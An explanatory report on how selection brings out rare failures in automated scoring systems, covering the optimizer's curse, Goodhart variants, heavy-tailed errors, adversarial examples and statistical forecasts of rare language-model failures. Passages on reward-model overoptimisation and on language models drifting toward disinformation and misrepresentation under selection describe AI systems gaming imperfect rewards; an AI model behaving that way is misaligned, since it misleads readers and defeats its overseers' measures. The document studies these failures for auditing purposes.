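# Detecting failures that selection brings out in automated scoring systems

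## Automated scores, their errors and the selection of cases

An automated scoring system is a computer program that gives each case a number or a class, which somebody then uses to make a decision. School authorities use such programs to grade essays, lenders to rank applicants, and house-buying firms to estimate what a home will sell for. The usual evidence of quality is an accuracy figure, which the maker gets by running the program on a batch of test cases and counting how often it is right. That figure describes only the batch. People, markets and optimisation programs often try many inputs and keep the ones that score well, and these may include most of the few cases that the program gets wrong, even if nobody intends this. An auditor who wants to find such failures in advance also has to search for them, and then work out what the search has proved.

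### Score, true value and error

Suppose an imaginary program grades school essays from 1 to 6 and is right on 999 of every 1,000. The true value is what the score ought to measure, here the quality of the essay. The scoring error is the score minus the true value, so an essay worth 2 that receives a 5 has a scoring error of plus 3. A one-point error is acceptable to a teacher who only wants to know which pupils need extra help, but not to a pupil whom it leaves one point short of a university place. A failure is a case whose scoring error is larger than the use of the score allows, so the same essay with the same score may be a failure in one use and not in another. If the tolerance is one point, "right on 999 of every 1,000" means that one essay in 1,000 receives a score more than a point away from its true value.

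Nobody can look up the true value of an essay, and physical measurement has a similar problem. JCGM's *2.16 measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value. According to a note in the entry, we can know the error when there is a single reference value, such as a standard with negligible uncertainty or a value fixed by convention, but not when the comparison is with a unique true value.

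For essays, the stand-in for true quality is a reference score, an independent judgement by people or a better instrument that an auditor compares with the program's score. Three experienced teachers could supply one by reading the essay without seeing the program's mark. The auditor then observes only the difference between two judgements, and the teachers may be the ones who are wrong. If they overrate essays with long words, as the program does, the audit will miss that error.

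### What selection does

Selection is any process that considers many cases and keeps some of them, and the selector is the person, market or program that does the keeping. George Price's *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published posthumously in 1995, seeks a definition that fits chemistry and commerce as well as animal breeding. Price starts with a set of items, each present in some amount and each with some measurable property, and compares it with the corresponding set afterwards. Selection has taken place if the later amounts are non-randomly related to the property. Drawing lots does not count, because its results are random. Selection also does not require anyone to have a preference. In recrystallisation, for example, impure crystals dissolve while pure ones grow. In the essay case, the items are drafts, the property is the score, and the amount is one copy of each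 draft before selection and one or none afterwards.

Price also gives the example of a prospector who picks out mineral samples by their visible gold. Silver happens to occur in the same mineral, so he gathers silver too, although he can hardly see it. Selecting essays for high scores can bring in scoring error in much the same way. The score is by definition the sum of the true value and the scoring error, and the selector sees only the sum. The selector therefore gathers both good essays and essays that the program over-rates, in a proportion that depends on how much the true value and the error each vary.

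Suppose a tutoring firm runs 5,000 sample essays through the grader. The grader will fail on about five of them. If those five are weak essays that received top marks, and the firm teaches its pupils to imitate them, the grader may fail on much of what those pupils write, even though its accuracy on everyone else's essays has not changed.

### Olsson's remark

Researchers who study how machine-learning programs fail have tended to assume an opponent. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines their central term, the adversarial example, as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Much of the literature covers a narrower case, the small perturbation, in which a researcher alters the pixels of a correctly classified image so slightly that a person typically sees no difference, yet the program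 assigns a new label.

In March 2019 the machine-learning researcher Catherine Olsson published an essay on Medium, for general readers, on why anyone should care about adversarial examples. She announced it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She distinguished unsolved research problems from threats that somebody might actually carry out, a distinction that in her experience the media and policy people often miss. In the essay, Olsson also wrote that the adversary need not be a person who looks for errors on purpose, since the search "can happen unintentionally any time a selection process with adverse incentives is applied". Her example was testing thousands of inputs to see which bring in the most clicks or money.

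A reader quoted the remark in a comment on the announcement and asked for a post or paper that covered it in more detail. The reader understood the problem with optimising for an imperfect measurement, but was unsure whether it had any link to small-perturbation adversarial examples beyond "general handwaving" about the faults of machine learning. The remark alone does not answer this fair question, because it includes no mechanism. To answer it, one first has to work out how errors behave when someone selects the cases with extreme scores.

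Upworthy, an American online publisher, tested headlines and images for clicks on nearly every article it ran. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 of these experiments, run from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 variants in total. For each article, writers and editors composed several "packages" of headline and image. The website showed each visitor one package at random and counted the clicks, about 1.5 for every hundred showings. Editors watched the totals on a dashboard, stopped the test when they judged that they had enough information, and published one package across the site, usually the best performer.

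The effect on style was large. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Upworthy's founders had an early success when they took a video captioned only with the speaker's name and his subject, family, and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The new version drew 17 million views. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* credits experiments at Upworthy and its contemporaries with identifying the style now called clickbait. In 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it would rank such headlines lower.

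Here the click rate is the score, and the true value is something like the article's worth to the person who opens it. The archive documents selection on a very large scale without an attacker. It records clicks but has no reference score for whether the article delivered what the headline promised, so it doesn't show how large the errors are.

### Four ways in which a failing case arrives

A case on which the program fails can turn up in ordinary use without anyone selecting it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have to cope with stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with pictures of road signs. For the essay grader, the equivalent is a pupil who answers the question with an excellent poem. Such cases make up one in a thousand of those the imaginary grader receives in ordinary use.

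A selector may also pick out failing cases without gaining anything from the errors. A prize committee that prints the fifty top-scoring essays unread may include over-rated ones because it cannot tell them apart from the rest. A training program can be in the same position. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports an experiment in which two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, two versions at a time, and twenty simulated readers chose between the versions. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, the program trained each model on the version that the majority preferred and discarded the other. The procedure did not reward falsehood as such, and the instructions told the models to be truthful. Yet undesirable content such as disinformation and misrepresentation became more frequent in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.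 The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 3.97 per cent for one model, Qwen, but fell from 7.78 to 6.64 per cent for the other, Llama, which was the one exception. The rates are mostly low and a language model played the readers, so the experiment makes this by-product of selection plausible but gives little evidence of its size among real audiences.

A selector has an adverse incentive when it is rewarded for scores that are wrong in a given direction. A tutor who is paid by the point has one, since an undeserved point earns as much as a deserved one. Upworthy also had one, to the extent that it wanted a large audience, because a click counted the same whether or not the article disappointed the reader. The tutor can end up selecting for errors without knowing that any scores are wrong, by trying one essay template after another, keeping whatever scores well, and having no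 reason to look further. The tutor would lose money if the errors were corrected, whereas an indifferent committee would presumably welcome the correction.

Some evidence suggests that selecting headlines for clicks need not produce clickbait if a second control discourages it. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a language model with one control that makes headlines more engaging and another that steers them away from clickbait. With both switched on, the headlines stayed closer to the source article, and the paper concludes that clickbait emerges when the negative constraint is missing. It leaves large-scale evaluation with human judges and real readers to future work. Someone with an incentive to leave the second control off would also still have to choose to switch it on.

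A deliberate attack differs from all this in that the attacker intends to cause the error. The failing input may look no different. Gilmer and colleagues state that an example is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and they describe a "test set attack" in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered cases in the hope that one will fail. They found something close to this among users of Not Hotdog, a phone application that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users who presumably had no special expertise fooled it, in some instances with plain photographs of a granola bar or a traffic cone.

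Official terminology covers only part of this subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures outside adversarial use. That boundary is reasonable for a security document, but it rules out the case of the anthology committee, and whether it admits the tutor's is uncertain at best.

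### What an attacker can do

"Secure against attack" has no definite meaning until we specify what the attacker can do, and Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on defences seldom do so. They ask what the attacker wants (one particular wrong answer, or any wrong answer) and what the attacker knows, which may be the model's entire inner workings or only the labels it returns to a limited number of queries. They also ask who moves first, because a defender who has already seen the attacker's inputs can train on them, while one who must publish the model first has to anticipate every attack. They give most attention to which inputs the attacker may submit. The essay examples in the table are this report's additions to theirs.

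| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Equivalent for an essay grader |
|---|---|---|
| A given case with changes that no human can detect | No convincing real case found | A pupil's essay with invisible characters added |
| A given case with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter | The same argument in padded wording |
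| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that passes both a face-recognition camera and the guards | An essay that a teacher would take for a pupil's own |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | Any text on the set topic |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition | Gibberish |

The choice of row matters a good deal in practice. Gilmer and colleagues tested a program for reading handwritten digits that had a defence against small pixel changes. Nobody had yet broken that defence under its own rules, but when the attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed legible, the program failed every time. A cruder method, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line at a random angle across the image and found an error after a median of six tries. A tutor has similar freedom,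 since a pupil may hand in any text. An audit that tried only tiny edits to existing essays would miss most of what a tutor could find.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is always present or that one never is. The paper reproduces a comparison of image classifiers in which one defence somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and was worth using only if the user expected attackers at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

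### Kinds of check

In a random audit, auditors randomly sample the cases that the system scores and compare each score with a reference score. The error rate in the sample is the best unbiased estimate of the error rate in the population it came from, as Gilmer and colleagues say of test error generally. The cases that a selector later sends may form a different population.

In a search audit, the auditor looks through many cases and keeps the worst failures, which is also a form of selection. The audit can find an essay that a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly miss, but the number of failures it collects does not estimate how common they are.

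A held-out check tests the selected result under conditions that were not used to select it. A tutor's winning template, for example, could be tested with new essay questions and a new panel of teachers. Gilmer and colleagues similarly propose leaving whole families of alterations out of a defence's training, then testing whether the defence still works against them.

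## What theory predicts when cases are selected

If a program's errors average zero over all the cases it scores, they can be expected to average zero over cases picked at random too. They generally won't average zero if the choice depends on the score, because a high score is partly a sign of a high error.

### The optimizer's curse

Companies often estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen project to disappoint them.

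The proof compares the winner, which is the case with the highest score, with the best case, which is the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best case's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best case's error. The true values alone determine which case is best, so if each case's error averages zero whatever the true values are, the best case's error also averages zero. The winner's error must then average zero or more, and it averages more than zero if errors sometimes give the highest score to a case other than the best. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent from one case to the next.

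The size of the effect depends on how close together the options' true values are. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper shows that this falls to 0.54 when the true values of neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart, where the chooser picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The original paper understated the problem, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation. Choosing among thousands of similar essay drafts is much closer to the case where all options are equal than to the case where they are three standard deviations apart.

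The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of all the options, and to move the noisiest estimates furthest. Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, treating the options as members of one population and using its spread to judge how far to trust an extreme estimate. A similar paper from a year later uses the same method, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's writers. If all the estimates are equally noisy, however, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the chooser takes the same option as before but with a more realistic idea of its value.

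### Three selectors and one set of cases

Suppose 10,000 cases each have a true value and an error, all drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of 10,000 such draws is about 3.9 on average, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5.

A selector who knows the true values and takes the best case gets an expected error of 0, since the true value contains no information about the error. A second selector sees only the scores and takes the highest one. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the highest averages about 5.4. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error with the same distribution, so on average each contributes half, or 2.7. A third selector gains from the error itself and takes the case with the largest overestimate. Homeowners who know what their houses would sell for are close to this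 position when a firm's program makes them offers, because by accepting they gain the amount of the program's overestimate.

| What the selector takes | Error, 100 cases | True value, 100 cases | Error, 10,000 cases | True value, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest true value | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Highest score | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Largest overestimate | 2.5 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

In every row, the expected error is the highest of the draws multiplied by the correlation between the selector's reward and the error. That correlation is 0 for the first selector, 0.71 for the second and 1 for the third. With normal errors, the expected error grows slowly with the number of cases, since going from 10,000 cases to a million only raises the highest draw from 3.9 to 4.9. The reward matters a good deal. The selector who gains from the error gets almost as large an error from 100 cases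 as the score-watcher gets from 10,000.

If the user of the score can tolerate an error of 3, only about one case in 740 is a failure by overestimate, but the top-scoring case of 10,000 has roughly a one-in-three chance of being one. That case is still a good choice, since a true value of 2.7 is better than that of more than 99 per cent of all cases, but the overestimate harms anyone who relies on its score of 5.4.

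### Errors that depend on the true value

The example assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which is doubtful for most real programs. An essay grader may well overrate weak essays in a familiar format and underrate excellent ones in an unusual format.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps the normal distribution but allows the error to be correlated with the true value. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the program tends to overrate weak cases. As the threshold m rises, the average true value of the cases scoring above it approaches m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). When a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as in the example.

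The fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, so every extra point of threshold lowers the average true value by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that true values vary more than errors do. An auditor would probably notice them anyway, because the numerator, a + c, is the covariance of true value and score over all cases. If it is negative, better cases tend to get lower scores even in a random sample. As long as the true value and the error are jointly normal, selection cannot turn a score that is useful on average into a harmful one.

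A random sample can still overstate how well the score ranks the top cases. In the three-selector example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 over all cases but only about 0.3 among the top 1 per cent. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation among selected cases goes to zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already found, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that it falls extremely slowly when errors are independent and normal.

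### Heavy tails

The assumption of normality matters more. Suppose the imaginary essay grader is now exactly right on 999 essays in every 1,000 and adds 10 points to the other one, regardless of its quality. Suppose also that true values are standard normal and the scale has no top mark. The top-scoring essay of 100 then has an average true value of 2.3. This average falls to 1.4 for 1,000 essays, then rises to 1.5 for 10,000 and 2.5 for 100,000.

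The drop happens because a batch of 1,000 essays will often contain one or two overrated essays, and an overrated essay gets the top score however bad it is. A batch of 100,000 contains about a hundred overrated essays, all overrated by the same amount, so the best of them gets the top score. The recovery depends on the errors being equal. If they vary widely in size, with ever larger errors on ever rarer essays, the essay with the largest error gets the top score whatever its quality, and on average it is only as good as an essay picked at random.

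Errors have a heavy tail when the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about cases that score above a threshold, assuming that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of the selected cases approaches the average for all cases as the threshold rises. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected cases grows without limit as the threshold rises.

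These results describe what happens when selection becomes extremely strict, but a user of scores would also like to know when to stop tightening it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how the average true value of the selected cases changes as selection tightens, assuming true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the average first rises and then falls sharply, back to its level without selection. With exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, it rises and then levels off. For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations suggest a rise, a fall and a second rise, much as with the essay grader above, but they could not prove this.

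They also offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If r is the correlation between score and true value, keeping a smaller share of the cases than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, the smallest safe share is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few scores used in place of human judgement could reach that, so it matters a good deal whether the errors of real scoring programs have heavy tails.

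Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers in order to train it. They used 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search program that altered sequences to raise the larger model's score found nothing above 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. This is mild evidence for light tails, because there are more than 10 to the power of 2,000 possible sequences, the reward models were small, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

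Earlier experiments with reward models had nevertheless found that true performance fell after long optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think that the explanation is dependence between error and true value, and they give an example of how this could work without heavy tails. Suppose that the program makes no errors on cases with true values above 1 or below −1, while on the middling cases in between its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. To score 10, a case needs either a true value of 10, which practically never occurs, or a middling true value and an error of 9 or more, which is merely very rare. Almost all cases with extreme scores are therefore middling, and stricter selection stops helping. (The paper puts the limit of the true value at 0. It works out at 1, since within the band a better case needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, but the growth stops in either case.)

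When errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on true value, selecting by score can be worse than useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors fall on the least valuable items, and selection drives the true value down to its minimum. In a case from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the true value falls without limit even though the errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so an auditor who measured only the average and variance would miss the problem.

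One precaution is to cap the score. A grader with a top mark of 6 can't overrate an essay by more than 5 points, so its errors cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But a cap may discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if they didn't affect its score.

### More than one round

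When errors are normally distributed, the error in the selected case grows slowly with the number of cases, but only if the selector does not build on earlier successes. A tutor probably would build on them, by running 100 essays through the grader, keeping the one with the highest score, writing 100 variations on it, and repeating this for ten rounds. If each variation changes the true value and the error by independent standard normal amounts, every round adds about 1.8 to both. The error is about 18 after ten rounds, compared with 2.3 for a single choice among 1,000 unrelated essays. Real essays would run out of such improvements long before the tenth round, and scores on a six-point scale would reach the maximum even sooner.

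The cases may also change the conditions under which the program scores them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation programs whose suggestions gradually shift a user's tastes. They drew 100,000 versions and scored each with a model of the user that underestimated this shift. Scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version available would have reached 56,539. The researchers acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. But it does show why a test on fixed data, which cannot react to the program, may miss the problem.

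### Goodhart's law with and without an adversary

The economist Charles Goodhart said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in paraphrase: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gilmer and colleagues consider robustness to adversarial examples one instance of this law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into four mechanisms, only one of which involves an adversary.

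Regressional Goodhart, also known as the optimizer's curse, occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four types to counter because Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument may measure wind speed well up to its design limit and read too low above it. An essay grader may have learned that longer essays are better, which might be true between 200 and 600 words but false at 5,000. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt. Both mechanisms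 require only a selector, not an opponent, so the editors who tested headlines at Upworthy could have encountered either one.

Causal Goodhart occurs only when the person using the measure intervenes. For example, someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version with language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

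Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they call supposedly historical, of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras until people began to breed them. The breeders wanted the money, as a tutor wants the marks, and did not set out to defeat the policy. Such agents cause failures through the other three mechanisms, by selecting harder, moving into unfamiliar regions or intervening. The adversary therefore affects which cases reach the program, and how many, more than how the program fails on them.

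### People who change their own features

Applicants can often change their features to improve their chances of selection. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. The Contestant, who knows the rule, may then change those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant gains from any change that costs less than 2 and turns a rejection into an acceptance. The Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features.

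Their example comes from studies that found a strong correlation between a pupil's success at school and the number of books at home. If a school used this number for admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants the households that started with more than 100 books, and 50 books cost 2 in the units of the game. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every household with more than 50 books will buy enough to pass. If it publishes a cut-off of 150, only households that started with more than 100 will find the purchase worthwhile, so the school again admits the right ones. The Jury's payoff leaves out what this solution costs those households, some of which have to buy nearly 50 books they don't need.

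Hardt and colleagues prove that a Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples if the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, as it does with books. For arbitrary costs, finding even an approximate solution is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They tested their method on spam-review data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong in several ways.

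The rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to find by choosing among existing cases. Rarity does not limit someone who can change a case, though they need the resources to make the change. A type of essay that no pupil has ever written could become common within a term if it is easy to learn and scores well, and a random audit from the previous year would contain no example of it.

A change in features does not always produce an error. A pupil who studies harder, for example, raises both the score and the true value. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal model to separate such improvement from gaming. People also may not respond as precisely as the game assumes. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfectly rational and informed people would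 produce sudden jumps in behaviour that researchers often do not observe. In the book example, many households would own exactly 150 books and none would own between 101 and 149. But if some families with 120 books have never heard of the rule, the raised cut-off wrongly excludes them.

### Why very small changes can be enough

Olsson's reader asked how unintentional selection relates to small perturbations, the barely visible changes that alter an image's label. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains much of the mechanism that connects them.

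A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, and the program mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies. Suppose also that a flat boundary separates the images it labels correctly from those it mislabels. Then only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the label is correct. That component is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.23 one time in a hundred. The boundary must therefore lie about 0.23 from the original image.

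The noise as a whole is much longer, typically 0.1 times the square root of 150,528, or about 39, because it is spread over many directions that have no effect on the label. A random search finds an error after about a hundred tries, at a distance of about 39, while a search in the right direction finds one roughly 170 times nearer. Ford and colleagues do the same calculation for smaller images of 3,072 numbers, where the noise is typically 5.54 long and the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

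Real image classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the approximation. For each test image, they found the amount of noise that produced an error rate of 1 per cent, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The largest deviation came from a model trained to resist small perturbations, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted. For one picture of a panda, the half-space formula predicted that the nearest error labelled "miniature poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246. They found one at 0.189, but when they searched for any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024. The formula predicts the general scale of these distances well but is a poor guide to the nearest error for a single image.

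A theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary shows that, for a program with a 1 per cent error rate in this noise, at least half of all the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Errors are farthest away when they fill a half-space. The theorem applies to noisy images, not to the clean original, but it does mean that removing nearby errors from noisy images requires making errors in noise very rare.

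Errors caused by small perturbations may still differ in kind from ordinary mistakes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial image task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced another genuine image from the task, 90 per cent of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary mistakes on hard cases.

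Someone who tests thousands of real headlines or essays chooses among genuine inputs, without knowing which direction of change leads to the nearest error. They are therefore unlikely to find the tiny, inexplicable perturbations that made adversarial examples famous, but they can find larger, more ordinary failures by keeping whatever scores well.

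## Random samples and forecasts of rare failures

A random audit requires no knowledge of how a program works or what its failures look like. But an audit of practical size will usually include no examples of a rare failure, so the auditor has to work out what a clean result means.

### The rule of three

If a program fails on a share p of all cases, a random audit of m cases finds no failure with probability (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) when p is small. This probability is about 5 per cent when pm is 3, so if the failure rate were above 3/m, the audit would find at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. The upper 95 per cent limit on its probability is 3 divided by the number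 of patients, if there are more than 30.

An audit of 3,000 essays that finds no failures thus puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, such an audit has only a 3 per cent chance of finding a failure, yet 10 million uses of the program will produce about 100 failures. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one needs about 300,000 cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate this low with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 10 million samples.

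The reference scores would also have to be extremely accurate. If a panel of teachers misjudges one essay in 1,000 badly enough to make a correct score look like a failure, an audit of 10 million essays will contain about 10,000 false alarms and 100 real failures.

The rule gives an upper limit, but people sometimes use it as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety applies the rule to side effects that nobody observed in the trials but that doctors reported once the drug was on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. For a drug tested on 300 patients, the rule would give a figure of 1 in 100 for a reaction that might affect one patient in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious limit in a later calculation may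 backfire, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate instead.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also grows when limits are combined. Suppose an exam has ten questions, and an audit of 300 answers to each finds no failure. The rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent for each question's failure rate, and the ten limits add up to 10 per cent. But if the ten rates added up to more than 1 per cent, an audit of these 3,000 answers would find a failure at least 95 per cent of the time.

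The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it treats the cases as independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes this assumption about repeated answers from a language model and acknowledges that correlated answers would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Essays can be correlated too. If 3,000 essays come from 30 schools and each school teaches its own format, the audit may tell us little more about formats than 30 independent cases would.

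### Failure as a probability

Most of the recent research on rare failures concerns language models that write answers. A judge, often another program, decides whether each answer is a failure. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent. A test with one answer per query therefore passes many queries on which the model has a small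 chance of failing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If 11 of 1,000 sampled answers to a query show the behaviour, the estimate is 1.1 per cent. They forecast the highest probabilities because much of the risk often comes from the queries that have them. Their forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries is p(n), the level that only one query in n reaches.

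### A straight line through the ten highest scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any real value, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a valid probability. A probability of 1.1 per cent becomes −1.51, and one of 50 per cent becomes 0.37.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this assumption means that log S(ψ) approaches a straight line at high scores:

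log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They estimate a and b by ordinary least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to about 1 in 100.

To extrapolate, let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n by definition, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

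−log n = aψ(n) + b, and therefore ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's last equation has log n − b where the line above it implies log n + b. The final step converts the score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Substituting ψ(n) gives −log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a), so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1.1 per cent and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 3.6 per cent. The line through these two points has a = −7.55 and b = −15.98. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 0.737 and adds 0.305 to the score.

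| One query in | −log p | Score ψ | Probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.51 | −1.51 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | −1.20 | 3.6% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.45 | −0.90 | 8.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.81 | −0.59 | 16% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in six, although no query in the test produced it more than about one time in 28. With the sign printed in the paper, the formula would give 94 per cent for the 1-in-100 query, but the measured figure was 1.1 per cent. The sign is presumably a misprint, not a mistake in the researchers' calculations.

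The forecast in this example depends heavily on a few queries. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 2.5 per cent, the same calculation would give 8 per cent at 1 in 100,000, and if it had a probability of 5 per cent, the calculation would give 27 per cent. A fit to ten points is less sensitive to any single query, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts still depend partly on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

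The choice of the Gumbel family is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues defend it partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, which is suggestive but not a proof. The line's forecasts would eventually be too high if no query could ever exceed some fixed probability, such as 5 per cent, and would be too low if the scores had a heavy tail.

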